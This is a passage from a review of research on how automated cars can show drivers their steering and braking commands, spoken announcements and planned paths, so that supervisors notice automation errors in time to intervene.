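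The apparatus may have hidden part of the benefit of feeling the command. The bar added weight and the participant's hand added resistance, so the operator followed the target less accurately when the joysticks were joined. Participants who felt the command did slightly better even though they were supervising a worse performance. However, practice may have inflated the benefit, because participants had practised supervising with a hand on the joystick but not while watching it. Several said they ignored the visible joystick or found it distracting, which is plausible because they were already watching three targets and a cursor.

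The experiment tested whether people can identify a controller's goal, which is only part of a supervisor's work. It involved no driving, automation errors or interventions.

### A steering wheel that moves and one that stays still

In most cars the steering wheel turns during automated driving, so researchers can test how much this movement helps supervisors by keeping the wheel still. *Assessment and Support of Error Recognition in Automated Driving* (Spießl, 2011) made this comparison with 29 drivers in a BMW simulator. The car drove itself at 60 km/h along a straight three-lane road, where signs showed which lane it should be in. At nine of the 90 signs it made an error by leaving a lane it should have kept, staying in a lane it should have left, or changing lanes in the wrong direction. The steering wheel stayed still in one version of the test, while in the other a motor turned it as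 the car steered.

While doing other tasks, drivers corrected errors sooner when the steering wheel moved. Their average response time fell from 2.17 to 1.41 seconds during a phone call, from 2.13 to 1.51 while reading short texts, and from 2.31 to 1.66 while searching a map.

A gain of 0.6 to 0.8 seconds would be very valuable on the road, but some of it probably came from how responses were measured rather than from feeling the command. With the still wheel, a response counted once the driver had turned it by 90 degrees, whereas with the moving wheel the driver only had to push against it with a torque of more than 3 newton metres, which takes less time.

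Response times to the two types of error give a further reason for doubt. Drivers with the moving wheel responded 0.76 seconds sooner when the car wrongly left its lane. They also responded 0.76 seconds sooner (1.74 seconds instead of 2.50) when the car wrongly stayed in its lane, even though there was no steering movement to feel. Spießl attributes this to the moving wheel keeping drivers more involved in the drive. The eye-tracking data fit this explanation, since drivers with the moving wheel looked back at the road about a tenth of a second sooner after a sign appeared and took shorter glances at the in-car screen. Some of them may also have noticed that the wheel was still when they expected it to turn.

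The moving wheel did not clearly reduce the number of errors that drivers missed altogether. In Spießl's table, drivers missed 50 of 783 errors with the still wheel and 31 of 783 with the moving one, but the difference was not significant. With the still wheel, drivers missed 26 errors during the reading and map tasks, even though they had looked at the road during the lane change in 24 of those cases.

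Needless interventions rose from 19 with the still wheel to 132 with the moving wheel during the same tasks. Only the moving-wheel version included an extra drive without a second task, which added another 58. Most were accidental, because drivers held the wheel too firmly as it began to turn and the system registered their grip as an attempt to steer. One driver did this 33 times. Spießl doubted that requiring a harder push would have helped much, and most participants already found 3 newton metres a strong resistance.

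### Sharing the wheel with the automation

These accidental takeovers happen because the same wheel displays the automation's command and receives the driver's. Haptic shared control uses this arrangement deliberately. The driver and the automation apply torque to the wheel at the same time, and the car follows the combined result. The driver can feel the automation's command and follow, adjust or resist it without switching the automation off.

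How well this works in an emergency depends on how strongly the automation turns the wheel. *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues, 2020) tested 48 drivers in a simulator. They steered at a fixed 60 km/h until a pedestrian, deer or vehicle entered the lane about a second ahead, and the automation then swerved left to avoid it. The automation's torque was weak for one group and strong for another. Holding the wheel 30 degrees away from the automation's target angle would take about 3 newton metres in the weak version and nearly 10 in the strong one. A third group could feel the torque, but their steering had no effect on the car during the manoeuvre.

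The researchers told participants that the automation would always help them. After eight correct swerves, it failed by either not responding to an obstacle or swerving into the oncoming lane for no reason.

| Crashes | Weak torque | Strong torque | Driver's steering ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation swerves correctly | 29 of 128 | 6 of 128 | 0 of 128 |
| Automation does nothing | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
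| Automation swerves needlessly | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

When the automation swerved needlessly, drivers in the strong-torque group reported that they recognised the failure but found it difficult to override the automation in time. The strong torque conveyed the steering command clearly but also made it harder to resist. The weak torque let more drivers correct a needless swerve, but it also let startled drivers disrupt many necessary ones. When the automation did nothing, the differences between the groups were not significant, which is unsurprising with eight drivers in each.

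*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* compared haptic shared control with traded control, in which only one party steers at a time. In the experiment, the car steered towards an undetected motorcycle. Under traded control, the automation released the wheel completely if the driver applied more than 0.2 newton metres of torque, and resumed steering once the driver had relaxed for more than a second. Each of the 24 drivers wore a virtual-reality headset and completed four trials in each mode. They could only steer, because the car's speed was fixed at 50 km/h.

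Drivers reacted sooner under shared control, had a longer minimum time to collision with the motorcycle, and needed less peak force. But the automation turned the wheel in both modes, so the experiment compares two ways of responding to the driver's push and cannot show whether feeling the automation's command is better than feeling nothing. The reaction times are also not quite comparable, because the researchers measured them to the moment the driver's torque began to oppose the automation's in one mode, and to the moment control passed to the driver in the other. The difference in time to collision does not depend on how reaction time was measured, although the evidence for it is weaker (p = 0.03).

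Some drivers said that gentle torque helped them understand what the car was about to do, but that strong torque felt intrusive. Drivers who reacted faster felt less in control, the opposite of what the researchers expected. One explanation the researchers suggest is that a late reaction requires a larger correction, which may feel more like being in charge. If so, asking drivers whether they feel in control is a poor way to judge this kind of display.

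### Previewing the next second of steering

An ordinary steering wheel shows only the present command, although the software has already planned further ahead. Johns, Mok and colleagues (2017) say in *Looking Ahead* that the steering and speed commands for roughly the next five seconds are predictable unless the sensor readings change suddenly. They built a simulator car whose steering wheel turned one second before the front wheels did. In another version the steering wheel moved normally, and a pattern of lights around its rim turned one second early.

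Sixty drivers used either the early wheel, the early lights or an ordinary wheel. Half of each group was told to keep their hands on the wheel and half to keep them off. All knew that they were responsible for safety, and 12 seconds before the failure a recorded voice reminded them to stay on the motorway. The car then lost track of the lane markings and followed another vehicle onto an exit ramp.

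Only six of the 60 drivers let the car leave the motorway. Among those who intervened, drivers whose steering wheel turned early switched off the automation 1.12 seconds after the front wheels began to turn, compared with 1.61 seconds for drivers with an ordinary wheel. They also stayed half a metre further from the exit lane. Both groups had a steering wheel that turned, so this comparison isolates the benefit of previewing a command, rather than showing the current one, better than any of the other experiments.

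The early wheel started moving one second before timing began, and its users gained about half of that second. They acted 2.12 seconds after their first cue, compared with 1.61 seconds for users of the ordinary wheel. Johns and colleagues observed that the steering wheel moves only slightly at motorway speeds, so drivers can easily overlook the movement. Some drivers may also have waited for the car's motion to confirm the cue from the wheel.

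The early lights brought no significant improvement. The early wheel's advantage did not depend significantly on whether drivers had their hands on it, so Gilbert and colleagues' finding that a felt command works better than a seen one may not explain that advantage. Johns and colleagues suggest that people already know how a steering wheel relates to a car's movement, but would need more than one session to learn how a ring of lights does.

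A steering wheel that turns one second before the front wheels do causes a problem at takeover. If the driver takes hold of it in a bend, the front wheels have to jump to match its position. The prototype made them do this as fast as possible, with no measurable harm, but the car had been travelling almost straight. The design also requires steer-by-wire, in which no mechanical link joins the steering wheel to the front wheels. The preview in the simulator was always accurate because the car was replaying a recorded drive. Real software changes its plan when it detects something new, so a preview would be least reliable in a sudden emergency.

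### Throttle and brakes

A preview of steering does not show changes in speed, so neither the early wheel nor the early lights gave warning when the simulator car braked for a driver who cut in. The closest evidence on speed control that Johns and colleagues cite is an experiment by Seppelt and Lee (2007) on adaptive cruise control, which uses the throttle and brakes to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead. Drivers who could see the state of the system responded better to events that exceeded its braking limits. Seppelt and Lee recommended giving drivers this information continuously. However, the system's state is not necessarily the same as its raw commands.

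A supervisor cannot tell from a zero reading on a brake gauge whether the software has recognised an obstacle, because braking late is normal. The car in the earlier example is travelling at 20 metres a second towards a stationary obstacle 120 metres ahead, and needs 67 metres to stop comfortably at 3 m/s². If it holds its speed until it is 67 metres away, the gauge will read zero for the first 2.7 seconds even if the software has recognised the obstacle.

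If the driver notices the missing brake command at the 67-metre point and takes another 1.5 seconds to act, the car is then 37 metres from the obstacle and the driver has to brake at 5.5 m/s². If the gauge showed the command one second early, the same driver could act with 57 metres left and brake at 3.5 m/s². If only half of that second turned into earlier action, as with the early steering wheel, the driver would have to brake at 4.3 m/s². A preview could therefore allow firm braking instead of an emergency stop, provided that the driver notices that the needle has not moved. Drawing the planned path on the windscreen extends the preview to several seconds and overlays it on the driver's view of the road.

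### When the command carries out a bad plan

The main objection to all these displays is that a command can carry out a bad plan perfectly. In the motorcycle experiment, the controller correctly followed a prerecorded path that was itself wrong. Gilbert and colleagues' formula has the same limitation, since u/Kp + y recovers the controller's target whether or not that target is right.

The objection is sound, but a command still helps people who already know what the car should do next, because it shows them sooner that the car is about to do something else. The car in the motorway experiment was also carrying out a bad plan perfectly, and the early wheel movement still helped drivers catch it. They knew that the car should stay on the motorway, so any turn towards the exit was wrong. The drivers in Spießl's experiment could likewise check the car against the road signs.

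Showing the commands helps much less when the right and wrong ones feel alike. The car in the motorcycle experiment kept pulling out to overtake and moving back in, so drivers had reason to expect frequent steering. A turn towards a motorcycle can feel the same as a turn into an empty lane, and drivers can tell them apart only by looking at the road. The commands are least informative when the car fails to act when it should, because the wheel and pedals then behave as they do on an empty road. Drivers in Spießl's experiment took longest to correct these errors, with or without a moving wheel.

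A supervisor cannot tell from a command alone whether it is wrong, so Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Arguing Machines*, compared the steering of Tesla's Autopilot with a neural network's. They trained the network to predict steering angles from video of the road, using recordings from 420 hours of driving with the first version of Autopilot. The network then ran alongside Autopilot, and a program added up the difference between their steering angles over one second. It signalled a disagreement if the total passed a threshold. The best threshold was equivalent to an average difference of about 3.3 degrees over that second.

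The researchers tested whether disagreement between the network and Autopilot could predict when the driver or the system would switch Autopilot off. The method classified one-second stretches of driving by whether a switch-off would follow within five seconds. Its accuracy was 90.4%, which is impressive given that it needs no access to Autopilot's internal workings. However, the stretches that counted as switch-offs included the first second afterwards, when the driver was already steering, so some of the disagreement may have been between the network and the driver. Drivers also switch Autopilot off for reasons unrelated to its mistakes.

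The remaining 9.6% would be a serious problem in daily use, because if the method wrongly flagged that share of ordinary driving, it would produce nearly six minutes of warnings every hour. The data contained 6,500 switch-offs, or about 15 an hour if they all came from the same 420 hours. A stricter threshold would reduce the false warnings but miss more real difficulties.

Fridman and colleagues also installed the system in a Tesla Model S. A large screen above the centre console showed both steering commands less than 200 milliseconds after the camera recorded the scene, with a red warning when they disagreed. In a rush-hour demonstration, the system appeared to give useful warnings several times. The researchers did not measure whether it helped drivers intervene sooner or better.

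Comparing two systems also fails to catch mistakes that both make. In the same paper's test of two image-recognition programs, the programs disagreed on 57.6% of the first program's errors and gave the same wrong answer on the other 42.4%. Similarly, two steering systems that both overlook a motorcycle would agree, and the driver would get no warning. Comparing steering angles would not show that the car should be braking for an obstacle straight ahead, either.

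## Announcing the next manoeuvre and the reason for it

Unlike a steering or brake command, a behaviour announcement can give the reason for a manoeuvre and can come several seconds before the car acts. It may contain the action ("car is braking"), the reason ("obstacle ahead") or a request to the driver ("please take over"), and many announcements combine these.

A driver who knows the car's next action can compare it with what they would do themselves, and if they also know the reason, they can check it against the road. If the car announces that it is braking for an obstacle and the road is empty, the software has probably detected something that is not there. Including the reason in a takeover request may help the driver find the problem faster.

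### "Car is braking" and "Obstacle ahead"

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, compared three wordings of a spoken message in a driving simulator. Their 64 participants, all students aged 18 to 27, drove a 12-kilometre course by hand, and the car intervened only to prevent collisions. When debris or a pedestrian suddenly appeared in the road, the car braked automatically. About a second before it braked, one group heard "Car is braking", another "Obstacle ahead" and a third "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead". The remaining participants heard no message.

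The researchers recorded collisions, speeding, missed stop signs, traffic-light violations, driving time and how often the car ran over the edge of the road. Only the last of these differed significantly between the groups. Drivers who heard only the action went over the edge 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who also heard the reason. When the message left out the action, the reason made no difference.

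Koo and colleagues conclude that action-only messages lead to dangerous driving and that the combined message is the safest. They suggest that "Car is braking" makes drivers feel that the car is in charge, so they become passive even about steering, which the car was not doing. Alternatively, they suggest that the message leaves drivers wondering why the car is braking. The experiment tested neither explanation. Koo and colleagues also credit the reason-only message with better driving, but drivers who heard "Obstacle ahead" stayed on the road no better than those who heard nothing.

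The message that gave both the action and the reason was the safest, but drivers who heard it reported the most anxiety, annoyance and frustration. Those who heard only the reason reported the least. The evidence for these emotional differences is weaker than the paper implies, because it gives a p-value below 0.001 beside a test statistic that corresponds to about 0.02. The printed averages also run in the opposite direction to the scale the paper describes. The acceptance result is more straightforward. Drivers who heard a reason, with or without the action, rated the car more highly on a combined score for being intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable (24.3 against 21.4).

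Koo and colleagues recommend giving both the action and the reason in critical situations, and the reason alone when safety is not at stake. This would work only if the car could tell the two situations apart, which it can't do in a silent failure. The experiment also provides little evidence about supervision, because the participants were steering throughout, the automatic braking was always correct, and nobody had to correct the car. It shows that a message can affect how people drive, but not whether it helps them catch a mistake.

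### Explaining before or after the car acts

*Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019), a University of Michigan study, tested the timing of a car's explanations. Each of the 32 participants took four simulated drives in a Level 4 car, with three unexpected events in each drive. In one drive the car explained its action seven seconds in advance, for example "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." In another it explained within a second after acting, and in a third it gave no explanation. In the remaining drive the car announced what it proposed to do and, seven seconds later, asked the participant to approve or reject it.

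Participants trusted the car significantly more when it explained itself in advance than when it explained itself late, asked for permission or gave no explanation. They also preferred the advance explanation to none. Average trust across the early and late explanations was no higher than with no explanation, so explaining did not raise trust by itself. Anxiety and mental workload did not differ significantly between the drives.

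The events varied between drives, which may account for some of the difference in trust. The early explanations concerned an oversized vehicle, a traffic jam and an approaching police car, while the late ones included a truck that had stopped abruptly.

Only the version that asked permission let participants prevent a manoeuvre, but their questionnaire answers did not show more trust in the car. They rated the car that asked as less intelligent than the one that explained its action and went ahead. When they ranked the four drives by trust, however, they placed the permission drive about level with the drive with the early explanation. Du and colleagues suggest that people may think a car that asks permission cannot decide for itself.

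These results all concern attitudes. The researchers told participants not to take over, and nobody did, so the experiment did not test whether an early explanation leads to better interventions. Seven seconds would be enough for many drivers to stop a wrong manoeuvre, whereas an explanation given after the action comes too late. Higher trust does not in itself make supervision safer, because a supervisor needs to distrust the car when it is wrong.

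### Speech and tones in takeover requests

How speech affects drivers' actions is easier to see in takeover requests. In *Driver compliance to take-over requests with different auditory outputs in conditional automation*, Forster, Naujoks and colleagues had 17 people read a magazine while a simulated Level 3 car drove at up to 130 km/h. Twenty seconds before the car reached a stretch with confusing lane markings, it sounded two short tones and showed a message on the windscreen. Each participant took two drives, and in one of them a recorded voice added, "Unclear lane ahead, please take over soon." The voice message, spoken in German, lasted 3.5 seconds and repeated only what was already on the display.

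| Average time from the start of the announcement | Tone only | Tone and speech |
|---|---|---|
| First glance at the road | 1.29 s | 1.42 s |
| At least one hand on the wheel | 7.84 s | 5.66 s |
| Both hands free for driving | 9.12 s | 6.13 s |
| Automation switched off | 9.86 s | 8.26 s |

Speech did not make drivers look up any sooner, presumably because the tone had already caught their attention. It did help them put down the magazine and reach for the wheel sooner, and both differences were significant, but the difference in the time they took to switch off the automation was not. One driver who heard only the tone was still holding the magazine when switching off the automation, which inflates the average of 9.12 seconds.

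The benefit of speech differed with the order of the drives. Drivers who heard the tone alone in their first drive were much faster with speech in their second, but those who started with speech were about equally fast in both. Forster and colleagues attribute the overall advantage of speech to the first group. Practice could produce the same pattern. If everyone is faster the second time, practice adds to the benefit of speech for drivers who heard it second and cancels it out for those who heard it first. Alternatively, the spoken message may have taught drivers what the tone meant, in which case a car might need speech only for the first few requests. Seventeen drivers with two takeovers each are too few to decide between these explanations.

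Sixteen of the 17 drivers preferred the speech, and the other thought it could become annoying if it came too often. Comfort and performance improved together in this experiment, unlike in Koo and colleagues' experiment, but these drivers had 20 seconds and no obstacle to avoid.

Words alone may not attract attention. In *The Effects of Multi-modal Takeover Request on Distracted Drivers' Takeover Performance*, 18 distracted drivers tried four combinations of signals. They found a symbol with speech easiest to understand but hard to notice, while vibration with speech alerted them effectively. These results fit Forster and colleagues' finding that the tone drew the driver's eyes to the road and the words helped with what came next.

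### How much a takeover cue should tell the driver

A takeover request can also indicate what the driver will have to do. Berger, Damm and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit in a laboratory task, reported in *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests*. Forty-five participants watched videos of a car driving along an empty four-lane road. A cue appeared for three-quarters of a second and indicated that they would have to change lane, that they would have to change speed, or that one of the two was coming, without specifying which. A sign then showed the target lane or speed, and participants pressed a left or right button.

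Participants responded in 585 milliseconds on average after an informative cue and 628 after an uninformative one. They made errors in fewer than 1% of trials with either cue. In half of the trials, the researchers interrupted participants between the cue and the sign by asking them to decide whether a string of letters was a real word. This simulated a distraction such as a phone ringing just after a takeover request. With the interruption, the benefit of the informative cue shrank from 50 to 37 milliseconds. Berger and colleagues recommend informative cues and suggest that cars block incoming calls and mute music during a takeover.

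The benefit was reliable but tiny. At 130 km/h, a car travels about a metre and a half in 43 milliseconds. A good cue could probably help more on the road, because participants knew that every video would end in a response and had only two buttons to choose from. A driver who looks up from a magazine needs seconds to work out what is happening. The experiment shows that people can use advance information to prepare a response, but its figures are a poor guide to how much time this would save in a real takeover.

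### Early warnings

A car that learns of a problem well ahead, perhaps from other vehicles, can warn the driver long before the handover. *Priming Drivers before Handover in Semi-Autonomous Cars*, by van der Heiden, Iqbal and Janssen, reports a simulator experiment with 24 drivers. In half of the drives, they transcribed a video or filled in a calendar on a phone. A voice announced "automation disabled" one second before they had to drive. In some drives they also heard beeps starting 20 seconds before the announcement, either in three separate bursts or in a continuous series that grew faster. After the handover they had to deal with fog, roadworks, a parked car or a dog crossing the road.

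The beeps drew drivers' attention back to the road. Drivers using the phone looked at the road for 23% of those 20 seconds without an early warning, 49% with the bursts and 54% with the accelerating beeps. With the accelerating beeps, they also stopped using the phone about twice as quickly as without a warning. Twelve drivers preferred the accelerating beeps, and twelve preferred the bursts, which they found less disruptive.

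Late responses were rarer with an early warning. Drivers took more than 0.6 seconds to brake or steer after the handover in nine of 48 trials without an early warning, five with the bursts and two with the accelerating beeps. The effect on safety was less clear. The researchers judged the driving unsafe in 13 of 96 handovers without an early warning, 13 with the bursts and eight with the accelerating beeps. Most of these incidents involved the dog, which some drivers tried to avoid by crossing into the oncoming lane. An early warning of beeps alone prepares drivers to act but doesn't help them choose what to do.

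Early warnings also seemed to make drivers less watchful. Before the beeps were due to start, drivers who were using the phone looked at the road only 4% or 5% of the time in drives with early warnings, compared with 9% in drives without them. Van der Heiden and colleagues think that drivers without early warnings checked the road more often because they had nothing else to rely on. A driver who usually gets 20 seconds' notice may therefore be less watchful during a silent failure, when the car doesn't detect the problem.

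### Manoeuvre cues that drivers feel

A driver who is watching a film or talking may miss a spoken message, so some designers have tried to announce manoeuvres through touch. Their devices signal the next manoeuvre with a code, such as a movement to one side, whereas the moving steering wheel reproduces the steering command itself.

Gowda, Sibi and colleagues (2015), in *Nudge*, tested three such devices on real roads. The first was a backrest with vibration motors at 48 points, which produced moving patterns on the driver's back. The other two used air bags, one to tilt the floor under the driver's feet and one to push the driver's shoulders. Thirty-five participants sat in the passenger seat of a car that they believed was driving itself, while a hidden person drove. The participants watched an animated film, and an experimenter in the back triggered the device about three seconds before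 each of seven manoeuvres. Participants used hand gestures to show what they thought the car would do. A control group made the same guesses without any device.

Participants responded fastest to the tilting floor and slowest to the vibrating backrest, whose patterns seemed to take longer to interpret. They guessed most accurately with the shoulder device, but it was uncomfortable and made some people angry. Trust differed little between the devices, and many participants said they trusted the car because it drove safely.

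The control group also often guessed the manoeuvre correctly before it happened, using the road and the car's motion. Gowda and colleagues had expected these participants to react only afterwards, and had chosen places where they thought the road alone would not give the manoeuvre away. These early guesses make it hard to say how much the devices added. The two kinds of device were also in different cars, and an operator must do more than predict a wrong turn to stop it.

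Designers also have to allow for the time a cue takes to reach the driver, which is much longer for scent than for vibration. In a small trial for *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, people noticed peppermint about three seconds after an experimenter sprayed it. In the main experiment, drivers reported smelling it in eight of 13 trials when the spray was timed to coincide with the takeover sound, but in only two of eight when it was timed three seconds earlier. Because drivers reported no smell in most of the early-scent trials, those trials provide little evidence about the value of an earlier warning.

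### Speech uses up the time budget

Speech can carry more detail than a vibration or a tone, but it takes longer. Hsu, DeCastro and colleagues estimate in *Timing the Message* (2025) that each word takes about 0.3 seconds. At that rate, Koo and colleagues' combined message lasted about two seconds. It started only one second before the car braked, so drivers would have heard the word "obstacle" when the car was already braking.

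Hsu and colleagues point out that people can often act before a message ends. They describe each message by its topic, its total length and the number of words a driver has to hear before knowing what to do. If that number is k, the driver's reaction delay is d and the time budget is B, all times being in seconds, the remaining time when the driver acts is

B − 0.3k − d

In the earlier example, a car travelling at 20 metres a second is six seconds from an obstacle. Suppose its spoken warning starts at once and the driver needs two seconds to react after hearing the instruction. If the warning is "Brake now, there is debris on the road", the driver can react after two words. They start braking with 3.4 seconds and 68 metres left, and need to brake at 2.9 m/s². If the order is reversed to "There is debris on the road, brake now", a driver who waits for the instruction has to hear all eight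 words. They start braking with 1.6 seconds and 32 metres left, and need to brake at 6.3 m/s², which is an emergency stop.

Hsu and colleagues note that a bare "Slow down!" may make a driver brake too hard and cause a rear-end collision, because it gives no idea of the danger. If the reason follows the instruction, as in "Slow down to avoid the left merging vehicle", the driver can start to slow after two words and learn the reason while doing so.

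The researchers then trained a program to decide when to warn a driver about merging traffic and how long each message should be. When they trained it as if messages took no time to deliver and drivers reacted instantly, the simulated driver got through safely in 28% of runs. Allowing for speaking time raised this to 87%, and also allowing for reaction delay raised it to 93%. But better timing could not make up for slow reactions in a separate spacecraft-landing game, where success fell from about 97% to 11% or less when the simulated pilot's reaction delay increased by one time step (about 0.3 seconds), from two to three.

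No people took part in these tests. The simulated drivers behaved exactly as the model assumed, and a language model estimated how soon a listener would understand each message. The percentages therefore show what happens when a designer ignores known delays, but cannot predict how many crashes a spoken warning would prevent on the road. Still, saying one extra word takes about seven times as long as the time an informative cue saved participants in Berger and colleagues' button-pressing task. A longer message is worthwhile only if it saves the driver more time in understanding the situation than it takes to say.

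### When the car should stay silent

A car that announces every manoeuvre will talk almost constantly in town. *When 2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) compared a car that spoke at every event with one that was more selective. Forty-one people aged 19 to 30 took virtual-reality rides as passengers while they watched the road or used a phone. The researchers decided in advance what the selective car would announce and when. It announced an approaching emergency vehicle at once, but waited 20 seconds before reporting a later arrival time or a blocked drop-off point. It did not mention a mild slowdown to passengers who were watching videos, or a pedestrian crossing and a work zone to passengers who were watching the road.

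| Average rating (1 to 7) | Spoke at every event | Spoke selectively |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | 4.50 | 5.09 |
| Interrupting | 3.71 | 2.14 |
| Useful | 4.51 | 3.71 |
| Trust in the decision to speak or not | 4.95 | 4.96 |

Passengers found the selective car less intrusive and more appropriate in its behaviour, but also less useful. The loss of usefulness came from the events the car did not announce. Waiting 20 seconds did not significantly reduce it. For the pedestrian crossing, the usefulness rating fell from 4.71 with a message to 2.39 without one, even though passengers could see the pedestrian.

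One participant said that hearing about an event such as the emergency vehicle "confirms that the car noticed the event too." This confirmation is more useful to a supervisor than to a passenger. If the car always announces the pedestrians it is yielding to, a missing announcement may mean it has not recognised one. If it leaves out the obvious cases, the supervisor can't tell whether an unannounced pedestrian has been recognised. However, announcements have to come early enough for the supervisor to notice a missing one and still have time to intervene, and a supervisor who hears hundreds of routine messages may stop listening.

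The more people trusted automated cars beforehand, the more appropriate they tended to find silence compared with speech (correlation 0.78). If drivers can choose how much the car talks, those least inclined to doubt it may therefore turn off the messages that could reveal its mistakes.

### Announcements based on mistaken perception

In most of these experiments the announcements were true. On the road, announcements depend on the same recognition software as the driving, so its mistakes can carry over into the explanation. The way software produces explanations can also introduce errors. In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) used a decision-tree program that predicts the car's action from the objects around it. If the prediction is correct, the program traces the conditions that led to it, keeps the most important ones and turns them into a sentence such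 as "Stopping because cyclist stopped on my lane." If the prediction is wrong, it produces the explanation from fixed rules and the simulator's record of what is really there.

A car on a real road has no such record. The method also reconstructs a likely reason after the event, so a supervisor could hear a sensible explanation for a manoeuvre that the car made for some other reason.

Omeiza and colleagues gave 39 participants in a virtual-reality simulator either vague explanations, which hid recognition errors, or specific ones with few or many errors. A typical error was mistaking a van for a bus, which hardly affects how the car should drive. Participants felt less safe and more anxious when specific explanations revealed many errors than when they revealed few. They could not take over, but they wanted to least when explanations were vague, and significantly less than when specific explanations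 contained many errors. An earlier experiment, *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (2023), found no significant effect of harmless errors on perceived safety or anxiety, so a few errors may not trouble people much.

These results might favour vague messages for passengers' comfort when recognition is poor, but they favour specific ones for supervisors, because a vague message removes evidence that the software is performing poorly. However, more detail could also lead to needless interventions. In *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), average confidence in the car's driving fell from 5.16 with accurate explanations to 3.68 with a low level of error and 2.84 with a high one, although the car drove equally well throughout. Comfort in relying on the car also fell, from 4.59 to 3.48 and 2.71. *What Did My Car Say?* (2024)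 reports that the difficulty and danger of the situation affected confidence more when explanations contained some errors than when they were accurate. People evidently judge the driving partly by the explanation, so a wrong explanation could prompt a supervisor to take over from a car that is driving correctly.

Missing an object is a more dangerous mistake than imagining one, and a stated reason does not reveal it. If the car announces an imagined object, the driver can look and see that nothing is there. But a car that has not recognised a motorcycle beside it might announce "moving left, lane clear". This would falsely reassure the driver, who might not look, even though they need to stop the manoeuvre. "Moving left" alone would not give that assurance, and it would give a driver who already knew about the motorcycle grounds to intervene.

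## Displaying the planned path and the objects the car has detected

An announcement such as "moving left, lane clear" gives the driver only the software's conclusion. A head-up display can show the detected objects and the planned path in the driver's forward view. On a conventional one, the graphics stay in a fixed spot and the driver has to work out what they refer to. An augmented-reality display lines them up with the scene, with a box around a detected pedestrian and the planned path drawn along the lane, so the driver can compare them with the road while looking ahead.

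### How a drawing can expose a silent failure

If the software misses a pedestrian crossing ahead, a display that shows both boxes and the planned path will show a person without a box standing on the path line. The missing box is easier to overlook than the path running through the pedestrian. To notice it, the driver has to spot the pedestrian unaided and then see that the box is absent, while the boxes around other road users compete for attention. The path narrows the search to the strip of road under the line. But the missing box can reveal the problem earlier, while the pedestrian is still on the pavement and the path looks harmless.

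The farther ahead the displayed path extends, the sooner a driver can see a problem. In the earlier example, a car travels at 20 metres a second towards a stationary obstacle. If the path covers the next three seconds of travel, it reaches the obstacle on the display when the car is 60 metres away. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond then has 30 metres left and must brake at 6.7 m/s², which is an emergency stop. If the path covers five seconds, it reaches the obstacle when the car is 100 metres away, so the same driver has 70 metres left and can brake at 2.9 m/s².

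The line showing the planned path must also convey speed, because a sound plan can lead straight towards an obstacle and stop short of it. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, 100 metres from an obstacle, and the software plans to start braking at 3 m/s² when the obstacle is 67 metres away. A line covering the next five seconds of travel would end 17 metres short of the obstacle. If the software had no plan to brake, the line would reach the obstacle. The operator could therefore see the difference 1.7 seconds earlier than on a brake gauge, which shows braking only once it starts.

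Distance looks compressed from the driver's seat. For eyes 1.2 metres above the road, that 17-metre gap spans about 0.14 degrees, roughly a quarter of the width of the full Moon, so designers also show speed in other ways. Wang and colleagues used a shaded area to show the car's current margin for braking and steering. Australian researchers coloured the path green when the car would accelerate or hold its speed, yellow when it would cruise and red when it would brake.

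### Boxes, paths and both together

Wang and colleagues compared boxes and paths in the same set of silent failures. Their 48 drivers, aged 23 to 42, were all familiar with driver-assistance systems and supervised a Level 2 car in a simulated city. Four groups of 12 had either no display, labelled boxes, a green path with the shaded area, or both the boxes and the path. In each group, six drivers drove by day and six at night.

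Every driver faced six failures. In three, the hazard was in plain view: a pedestrian crossing against a red light, a parked car pulling out, and roadworks. In the other three, the hazard was hidden at first. One pedestrian stepped out from behind an advertising board and another from behind a parked vehicle, and trees and fences hid crossing traffic at a junction. The hazard, or the object hiding it, was in view for 8 to 15 seconds. The car gave no warning, so the only clues on the display were a missing box, a path that ran through the hazard, or both. Each driver had practised with their display beforehand, and the practice included one silent failure, so they knew what kind of mistake to expect.

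After each event, drivers rated their situation awareness and their trust in the car.

| Compared with no display | Situation awareness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.61 higher | No significant difference |
| Path | No significant difference | 15.5 higher |
| Both | No significant difference | 20.8 higher |

Awareness ratings averaged 5.2 with a standard deviation of 0.9, so the boxes raised them by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Trust averaged 45.7 with a standard deviation of 27.1. Drivers who saw only the boxes rated their awareness 0.45 points higher than drivers who saw both the boxes and the planned path.

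The rise in trust may not be a good sign, because the car failed in all six events. Drivers who could see the path trusted the car more even though it had just planned to drive into something. Their greater trust would be reasonable if they were relying on the display to reveal the next mistake, but not if they were relying on the car's driving, and a single trust score cannot distinguish between the two.

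Drivers took over before the collision in 186 events and failed in 32. The type of display had no significant effect on success after accounting for awareness, perceived safety and driving conditions. Light and visibility had much larger effects. The odds of a successful takeover at night were about one-fifteenth of those by day, and drivers had 0.59 seconds less left. The odds were about nine times as high when the hazard was in plain view as when it was hidden, and drivers had 1.06 seconds more left.

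These displays also reveal less when a hazard is hidden. Even a car that is working properly cannot put a box around a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle, and its planned path would normally run past that vehicle. Until the pedestrian steps out, the display looks the same whether or not the car is about to fail. The displays may therefore have helped more with visible hazards, but Wang and colleagues had too few drivers to test this reliably and left the comparison out.

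The successes and failures total 218 events, but 48 drivers with six events each should have produced 288. If the missing events were unevenly distributed, the comparison between displays could change.

### Whether awareness explains the takeovers

Wang and colleagues argue that the displays improved takeovers by improving awareness. They tested this with a mediation model, which splits the effect of having a display into an effect through awareness and a direct effect. The effect through awareness is how much the display raises awareness multiplied by how much awareness raises the chance of success. For the boxes, that is 0.840 × 0.512, or about 0.43. The direct effect is the difference that remains between drivers with and without the display who have equal awareness.

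| Effect on takeover success, compared with no display | Through awareness | Direct | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.431 | 0.009 | 0.440 |
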